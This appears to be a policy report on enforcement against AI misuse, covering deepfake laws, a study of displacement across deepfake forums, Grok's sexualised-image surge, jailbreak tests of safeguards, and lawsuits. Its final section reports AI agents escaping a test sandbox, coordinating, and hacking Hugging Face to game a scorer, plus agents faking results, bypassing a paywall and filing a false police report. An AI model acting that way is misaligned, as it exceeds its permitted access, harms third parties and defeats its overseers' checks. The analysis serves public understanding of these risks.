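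Three federal defendants under the Take It Down Act are very few compared with the activity the Act covers. Users started 42,234 discussions on one section of the forum 4chan in 48 weeks of 2024 and 2025. Researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 of them and found that 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, which implies about 36,000 requests in all. The comparison is rough because many users live outside the United States, one person can make many requests, and asking for an image is not the same offence as publishing one. Beck's count also leaves out prosecutions under state law. Even so, a user of that forum had little reason to expect a federal prosecution.

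### What happened after Congress passed the law

The 4chan figures come from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), which examines whether the Take It Down Act reduced the sharing of sexual deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and followed three other forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. They named 4chan but called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

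A simple comparison of activity before and after April would mislead if pornography forums were growing anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they took other sections of the same forum, such as those for amateur or professional pornography, and gave each one a weight. The weights add up to one, and a computer chooses them so that the weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the shock. Afterwards, the same average serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the shock:

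Effect in a week = actual activity − weighted average of activity in the other sections

For example, if a deepfake section received 1,500 posts in a week and the weighted average was 1,000, the estimated effect would be 500 extra posts.

To judge whether the gap might be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the shock had hit that section instead. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the weighted average fitted after the shock than before. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 50, the p-value is 1/50, or 0.02. A low p-value means a gap this unusual would seldom appear in a section the shock had not affected.

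| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap from expected level | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
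| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Five of the seven measures rose well above the expected level. "Fakes" stayed close to it, and "Celebrities" fell below it, though the drop could easily be due to chance. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity between sites without reducing it overall. They compare this with the effect of two 2018 US laws against sex trafficking. After these laws, two large sex advertising sites closed and offshore sites gained visitors within months.

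The study gives good reason to doubt that passing the law caused a large, immediate fall in deepfake activity, but it is much weaker evidence that the law had no deterrent effect. Some MrDeepfakes users would have moved to other forums when the site closed, even if the law had frightened others into stopping. Activity on those forums could then have risen while total activity fell.

Displacement from MrDeepfakes probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. That site received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. The difference is large, although MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than its average by the end, and posts on different sites aren't equivalent.

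Website A also began to grow faster than expected in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or they may have been responding to Britain's Online Safety Act, which set a 16 March deadline for websites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis from that date and found a similar gap of 762.7 posts a week, but they could not separate the effects of the two laws.

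Better or cheaper AI tools are another possible cause. If new tools made deepfakes easier to produce in the spring of 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster than sections for ordinary pornography even if the law had not changed. The synthetic control could not account for this because it consists of those ordinary sections. The results from Website B fit this explanation, since the "AI-generated" section grew and the other two did not. That section is an imperfect measure of deepfakes, because an AI-generated image may not show a real person and users choose their own tags.

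The statistical evidence for 4chan is weak. With only ten sections to compare, even a first-place rank gives a p-value of 0.10, so no result could have met the usual 0.05 threshold. The whole site was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the shock.

### Whether more enforcement would deter

Supporters of the act can fairly reply that the government had barely begun to enforce it when the study's data ended in September 2025. Strahler pleaded guilty more than six months later, and the first sentence came almost a year after the last week of data. The study therefore tests how people responded to news of a law, and research on deterrence suggests that news of a penalty nobody had yet received would have little effect. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, treated the CFake seizure of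 June 2026 as a beginning and hoped for "strong, ongoing enforcement."

In theory, modest enforcement could also help, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. When they believe the risk of detection is very low, a small increase may change their behaviour a lot. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) attributes this point to the economist Steven Durlauf and to Nagin. But offenders have to notice the increase. A news report about Strahler may not worry a man who thinks of himself as a hobbyist and not a stalker. The notices that police left on CFake's pages may deter people more, because the site's users see them when they try to return.

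Prosecuting enough people to deter misuse would still be difficult. Website A's deepfake section had 10,941 contributors during the study. Even if American law could reach all of them, three prosecutions would give each contributor about a 0.03% chance of being prosecuted, and 300 would raise it to just under 3%. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, accepts that deterrence works and that it depends most on whether people believe they will be caught. But he reports that researchers think it takes a lot of resources to achieve small gains in compliance.

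Prosecutors can improve these odds by concentrating on the worst offenders. The National Institute of Justice estimates that 2% to 5% of offenders commit at least half of all crimes, though it warns that nobody can reliably identify them early in their criminal careers. Identifying them may be easier online, where forums often show how much each member has posted. The first federal cases fit this strategy because they involve people with many victims or millions of views. Beck doubts that the strategy will work as well against the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images of one person.

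### What prosecution achieves without deterrence

A prison sentence also prevents the offender from committing crimes against the public while he is locked up, an effect called incapacitation. Local police first arrested Strahler early in 2025, after he admitted sending the messages. He kept harassing his victims after his release, despite an order not to contact the first woman, and continued after he was arrested and charged again in April. Federal custody could stop him. Marsh's altered photographs first appeared on his phone shortly after he finished probation for voyeurism.

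These two men are not typical, since courts imprison people like them partly because they reoffend. But their cases support long sentences more as a way to incapacitate offenders than as a way to deter them. However, offending falls steeply from about the age of 35, according to the National Institute of Justice, so the later years of a long sentence usually prevent less crime than the first. Nagin adds that imprisonment seems to leave later offending unchanged or increase it slightly, compared with punishments outside prison. If the prisoner ran a popular service, a competitor may also take over his customers.

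Victims may want redress more than they want the offender in prison. A fraudster who still has the money can repay it, but for sexual images the most useful remedy is often removal. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove reported images, and make a reasonable effort to remove identical copies, within 48 hours. Victims can still use state laws, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General.

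Authorities can also remove a whole site. In September 2026, New York prosecutors seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Seizure helps even when prosecutors can't identify the people who made the images, but it depends on reaching the operator or the company that manages the web address. Website A, whose infrastructure seems connected to Belize, offers no formal way to request removal.

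A conviction also expresses public condemnation. It shows the victim that the community regards what happened as a serious wrong, not a prank, which has value even if no other offender hears of it. Condemnation might also reduce misuse in the long run by changing what people consider acceptable. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that a lack of condemnation may be one reason laws on sexual deepfakes have had so little effect, but they did not test this.

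### How companies' records help investigators

Since the chance of being caught matters so much, anything that helps the police identify misusers should strengthen deterrence. Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026) suggests that investigators in the cases against Shannon and Hernandez used account records, social media and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection). Beck adds that the FBI matched one man's profile picture on a pornography site to his driving-licence records. These methods start from the account that published the images, so they work less well when someone sends an image through a disposable account or plays a cloned voice over the telephone.

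The developer of a hosted AI service could give investigators a second way to identify a suspect. It would first have to recognise an image or recording as its service's output, as ElevenLabs did with the fake Biden message. It could then search its logs for the account that produced the file and, in response to a legal demand, give the police the customer's payment details and IP address. The prompts might also help prove intent. A man who uploaded a colleague's photograph and asked the model to undress her would find it harder to claim that he thought the image was harmless.

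Each step depends on choices the company made earlier. If it keeps no logs, the police have nothing to request, and if it asks new customers only for an email address, the logs may lead to a false name. A legislature could require hosted services to keep certain records for a limited time. That would be a product mandate, but much of its benefit would come through prosecution, so a government that relies mainly on punishing misusers has a particular reason to want it.

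An account ban is much faster than an arrest, but it can make an arrest harder by alerting the customer, who may then delete evidence from his own devices. The company should therefore preserve its records before it closes the account. The company can also report serious cases to the police and sue the user. Beck reports that in July 2026 X sued a Grok user for misusing the chatbot, after he was arrested over the exploitation of minors.

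A ban from one service would have done little to stop Strahler, who could have switched to any of the others on his phone. But if even one service had kept logs and reported him after his first arrest, the police might have learned about the other victims before they searched his phone.

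## Do built-in safeguards reduce misuse or move it elsewhere?

Some people who misuse AI would give up if the first tool they tried refused, while others, like Strahler, could switch to another. The best-documented example involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, its users received a warning and then faced a series of restrictions within two weeks.

### The surge on Grok

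Grok has a public account on X, a social network with the same parent company as xAI. Anyone can reply to a photo and ask the account to alter it, and the result appears publicly in the thread. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses, reports that xAI knew people might use its model to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the risk of occasional sexual deepfakes as "low". Part of its plan was to limit what people could do without logging in, so that it could trace misuse to an account and ban the user. It had not considered what would happen if many users misused the model at once.

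On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an image-editing button to pictures on X. By 28 December, xAI and X knew that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent, and the Grok account had posted an apology for an image of two young girls. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. That day, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and in the nine days from then to 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

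According to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users. The following week, it announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

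Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's detailed figures.

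| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% (12,995 images) |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

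The second estimate is higher mainly because it covers more kinds of images. Sampling error is small in a sample of 20,000, except for the estimate of 23,338 images of children, which is based on 101 images. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total is a count of victims. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that a sizeable part of the visible material came from adult performers who asked Grok to undress their own pictures. But in AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, which is consistent with reports of users targeting strangers.

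X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed their safeguards. AI Forensics, which collected 50,000 requests, reports that simple, direct requests worked. Each account could be true of some users, but we can learn little about how well a serious safeguard would perform from one that fails to stop a plain request.

### Did the warning or the restrictions work?

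Musk's warning had no obvious effect. News reports cited by the commissioner put Grok's output at more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour by 8 January, five days after the warning. But this was a poor test of deterrence. The warning concerned illegal content, and a user who put an adult stranger in a bikini may have believed, sometimes correctly, that this was legal. Musk had also helped to popularise the joke, and nobody had yet gone to prison for using Grok in this way.

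A much clearer change followed the restrictions. Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share of images in its sample showing people in minimal clothing fell from 53% between 25 December and 1 January to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they carried on at the same rate and nobody subscribed to join them, total output would have fallen to 22% of its earlier level. If the share showing minimal clothing also fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have dropped, by this rough estimate, to about 4% of its earlier level (0.22 × 10 ÷ 53).

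A paywall changes who can ask but has no obvious effect on what they ask for, so the fall in the share suggests that a filter was also working. xAI told the commissioner that on 8 January it had also begun to stop the public account from answering requests for sexual deepfakes, which would explain why the share fell before X announced its wider block.

X itself reported a much less impressive result, telling the commissioner in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The commissioner found this insufficient because X did not explain what total had halved and because users could still make such images. xAI supplied no measurements for its separate app and website.

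The fall in images on the public account is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because no comparable group of users kept the old version of Grok. We therefore don't know how many images users would have made in mid-January without the restriction. Indicator had predicted that the bikini requests would "probably peter out" as the trend passed, so some users might have stopped anyway.

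Other users may have moved to the separate Grok app or website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that the app still made images for people who had not subscribed. xAI says it extended its block on sexual deepfakes to the app and website on 14 January. But AI Forensics could still make sexualised images of people with Grok on 20 January, and Conger and colleagues reported two days later that the restrictions did not cover the app or the website. On whether the block worked, these outside checks are more convincing than the company's account. AI Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found mostly nudity or sexual activity, far more explicit than the images on X. That sample doesn't show how many of the users had come from the public account.

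The companies also acted under heavy pressure. AFP's *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images* (2026) reported that by 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. Some users may have stopped because they read about the investigations and worried about the police. The effects of the restrictions and the threat of enforcement therefore cannot be fully separated, although the sudden change in who could make images is hard to attribute to anything but the paywall.

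A second possible benefit of the paywall was that subscribers with credit card details on file are in theory easier to identify (Fortune, 2026). The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* adds that banned subscribers find it harder to open new accounts. Critics of the paywall objected that X was now selling the ability to abuse people. They had a point about the paywall alone, because without a filter, paying customers could have kept making images that undressed strangers.

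### The investigations after eleven months

On 11 June 2026, the Canadian commissioner reported that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images for sexual deepfakes without valid consent. The commissioner also found that the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical measures after starting their crisis procedure, and thought that strong safeguards at launch could probably have prevented the harm at a comparable cost. The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend Grok's image generator, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular checks for new deepfakes.

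The safeguards still had gaps that summer. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found explicit images of prominent women on Grok. xAI removed the links the journalists had uncovered.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has narrowed its investigation. It opened the case on 12 January and decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so the investigation now concerns X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that since 14 October the regulator has concentrated on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom has made no finding, but if it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

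The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, was also unresolved on 3 December. Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, though X had built it into the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok whether it was part of X's service or a related system. She wonders whether the EU needed new rules as much as vigorous enforcement of the ones it had.

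AI Forensics notes that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and app, so the law was weakest where users could go when X tightened its controls. The EU's new nudification ban applies to the image generator wherever people use it.

Other authorities have responded differently. French prosecutors raided X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk for questioning, The Republic reported. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry on 17 February (Kapoor, 2026, *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes*), two weeks after Britain's did. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January after X added safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

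The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, on 23 November over non-consensual sexual images generated by Grok. The Record (2026), in *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, quotes Virginia's claim that for these companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Both states allege that the companies lied about their protections and that Grok can still make such images. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a further argument from Oregon, that the companies broke the law on trade practices just by making Grok available without good enough protections. No court has ruled on the allegations.

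The demands of an earlier group of attorneys general included both an end to Grok's ability to make the images and action against the users who had made illegal ones, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

### Safeguards in hosted services

Grok started with unusually weak safeguards, and other developers have published tests of much stronger ones. A common measure of their strength is resistance to "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

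Anthropic tested filters that screen both the user's request and the model's answer, mainly to stop the model from helping with chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer version had not produced a universal jailbreak.

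The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that the institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break the later model's.

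Needing seven hours of expert work to break a safeguard would deter nearly everyone who wants a quick answer, but very few members of a well-funded criminal group. The seven hours also applies only to the first success. If that person publishes the jailbreak, the next user needs only minutes. On a hosted service, the company can then change the filter, so the delay is more useful when the company monitors for jailbreaks.

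These tests cover the subjects that developers guard most heavily, not everyday misuse such as scam emails. They measure how often attacks succeed, and no company has shown how many crimes its filters prevented.

Safeguards differ greatly between developers, which makes it easier for people who want to misuse AI to switch to a less protected model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A mandate that covered only American developers would leave DeepSeek's models available for misuse.

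Even the better-protected services sometimes fail to block simpler requests. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a WIRED finding that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to alter photos of women so that they appeared in bikinis. A Grok user blocked by the January filter could therefore try other mainstream chatbots.

When refusals fail, a hosted service can still catch misuse later through monitoring. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had got round Claude's safeguards and used it against about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The company noticed the activity in September and limited the damage by banning the accounts as it identified them and alerting the victims, though some damage had already been done.

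### Safeguards in open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't fix its safeguards in copies people have already downloaded, and determined users can remove them. Ding and colleagues report that people have made tens of thousands of variants of models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux to produce intimate images, mostly of women, without consent. People are now making such variants of video models too.

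A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and other organisations filtered material about biological threats out of text models' training data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about those threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with ordinary safeguards added after training, and they did about as well on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, so someone who already had the right documents could get some help.

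Filtering training data is probably less suitable for preventing sexual deepfakes, because a model can combine what it has learned about faces, bodies and swimwear from ordinary photographs. Ding and colleagues cite research in which image models could still produce child sexual abuse material after developers filtered their training data. Earlier versions also remain available. When Stability AI removed most nudity from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, users who disliked the change could keep running version 1.5.

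Developers can also test what a misuser could do with a model before they publish its weights. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer attacks. The fine-tuned version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability, and the company released the original model. Such tests let a developer withhold a model whose misuse would be catastrophic, but they don't make a model harder to misuse.

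Running an altered model takes some skill, but people without that skill can ask someone else to do it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes how this works on 4chan, where people request sexual images of a particular person and others make them for free, with no restriction on who the target may be. MrDeepfakes, by contrast, limited its targets to celebrities and charged for custom work.

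### Immobilisers and OxyContin

Since researchers have not measured how much AI misuse moves between tools, evidence from older products is useful. An engine immobiliser prevents a car from starting without the right electronic key, and the European Union has required one in every new car since 1998. In *The Engine Immobiliser*, Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard (2016) studied car thefts in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. The rule applied by year of manufacture, so they could compare thefts of otherwise similar models built before and after it took effect.

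Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the engine immobiliser cut the rate of car theft by roughly half, after subtracting the extra thefts of cars that didn't have one. Some thieves switched to unprotected cars, but far fewer than the device stopped. Each prevented theft cost about €1,500, which van Ours and Vollaard put at a fraction of the benefit to society.

OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, is an American example with the opposite result. People who misused it often crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula (2018) examined the consequences in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*.

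Because the new tablet reached every state at the same time, the researchers compared states where misuse of OxyContin had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths rose more in the first group, starting soon after the change, as would be expected if the new tablet had led people to switch to heroin. The researchers attributed as much as 80% of the threefold increase in American heroin deaths after 2010 to the new tablet.

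The tablet reduced misuse of OxyContin, as its designers intended. But many users were dependent on opioids, and dealers were already selling heroin, which was cheap and more dangerous. Joyriders had no comparable need to steal cars, and older cars were often less attractive targets. The number of unprotected cars also shrank each year as owners scrapped them.

### When displacement is large

The two cases differ in how many misusers switched and in how much harm they did afterwards. Both can go into one formula:

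Net reduction in harm = harm prevented on the product × (1 − *d* × *r*)

Here *d* is the share of prevented misuse that reappears elsewhere, and *r* is how harmful the displaced misuse is relative to the original. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a safeguard prevents $10 million of harm but 40% of the misuse moves to another tool. If the misuse is equally harmful there, the net benefit is $6 million. If it is three times as harmful, *d* × *r* is 1.2 and total harm rises by $2 million. Heroin had a high *r*, so the new tablet could do damage even though not everyone switched.

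Complete displacement seems to be uncommon for ordinary crime. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the reverse, a fall in crime nearby, in 27%. Most of those measures concerned physical places, where a burglar has to travel to find another target. Opening another website takes a few seconds, so AI misuse is probably displaced more often than the crimes in the review.

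Whether misuse moves elsewhere depends on users' motives at least as much as on how easily they can switch tools. Many Grok users seem to have joined a craze because making an image took one sentence and an audience was waiting. By comparison, Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, after years of operation. Videos and still images are not equivalent, and there is no public count of images made with undressing apps. Still, most of Grok's millions of images probably would not have been made without it, so removing such an easy tool should prevent a good deal of misuse rather than move it elsewhere.

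Members of a dedicated forum are more likely to move elsewhere, as the OxyContin users did. Reddit banned its main deepfake community, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and many of them moved to MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity rose on other forums after MrDeepfakes closed in 2025. Ding and colleagues call this "whack-a-mole" because another model or app appears soon after one disappears.

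Misuse that moves elsewhere can also do less harm. A sexual image made in a private app may never reach the woman's colleagues, whereas Grok's public account posted such images under the woman's own photograph. But private images can be more explicit, and a blackmailer can use one without showing it to anyone but the victim. To know whether moving the images off X had helped, a regulator would have to measure how many people made and what they did with them.

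For fraud, *d* probably depends on how much better the protected product is than its substitutes. If a free model on a laptop clones a voice nearly as well as a paid service, a professional fraudster loses little by switching, while someone who wants to impersonate a relative once may not bother. A legislature can reduce switching between hosted services by requiring safeguards in all of them at once, as the EU did with new cars. But downloaded models don't wear out as old cars do, so people can keep using unprotected ones.

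## Harms with no misuser who can answer for them

A fraudster who switches to another tool can still go to prison if the police find him, but misuse enforcement has little to offer in two situations. In the first, an AI agent (a system that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out a task with little human direction) does something that no person intended, so there is nobody to convict. In the second, there may be a culprit, but the harm is too large for him or the developer ever to repay.

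### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack software in an environment it believed was isolated. Hundreds of agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

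Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

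Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A court cannot usefully punish an agent, which has no money or liberty to lose. The engineers who ran the test would be hard to convict of hacking because, as Paul Ohm told the Senate, prosecutors must prove intent.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so the break-in was not a freak event. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes two mundane cases, in which one agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got past a paywall to read the state of Georgia's vote counts. The news reports cited in the complaint link both agents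 to Anthropic.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

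Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. He says the company publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to his investigators that there had been more than 80. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also complained that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

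Wijk and colleagues found evidence that supports the allegation that OpenAI failed to contain its agents. But they did not examine the earlier incidents during training, so their report cannot establish whether OpenAI ignored warnings.

The suit relies on two old, broad laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance, which the state codified in 1872, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither requires Bonta to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

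He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. Unless the court counts violations that way, the order to change the company's practices would probably matter much more than the penalties.

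Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The complaint about being singled out is a fair criticism of making safety policy through lawsuits, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, but it is a weak defence against the allegation that OpenAI itself was careless.

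Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on his allegations.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a much broader case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI allege that the companies cannot control their most advanced systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. As evidence, they cite recent incidents involving agents, along with statements by the companies' leaders. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

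The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including building AI systems that improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

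A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. This may be why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By 13 November, the day after the nonprofits sued, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

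The nonprofits will probably find it harder to get what they want than Bonta will, because they are asking a judge to halt an industry, largely over what it may do in future. Bonta wants a judge to correct specific failures at one company after a specific attack. Amodei's estimate is good evidence that Anthropic knew of a serious risk, but it is one man's guess about its size.

Other states have pursued OpenAI as a company. In August, Alabama's attorney general demanded information about its safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not decided by mid-November. After Florida's request, Pusateri said that OpenAI had paused training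 its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The break-in might have led to that pause even without a lawsuit.

### A disaster too large to repay

The break-in did limited damage, and OpenAI could easily compensate Hugging Face for it. Liability works much less well when a company could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. Shavell gave this as one of his reasons for favoring regulation.

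Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI product has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, for a net benefit to society of $30 million a year.

The developer has only $1 billion to lose. If it must pay for any disaster, up to everything it has, its expected loss is $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it. It would have to spend $20 million to save $5 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $4 billion to lose.

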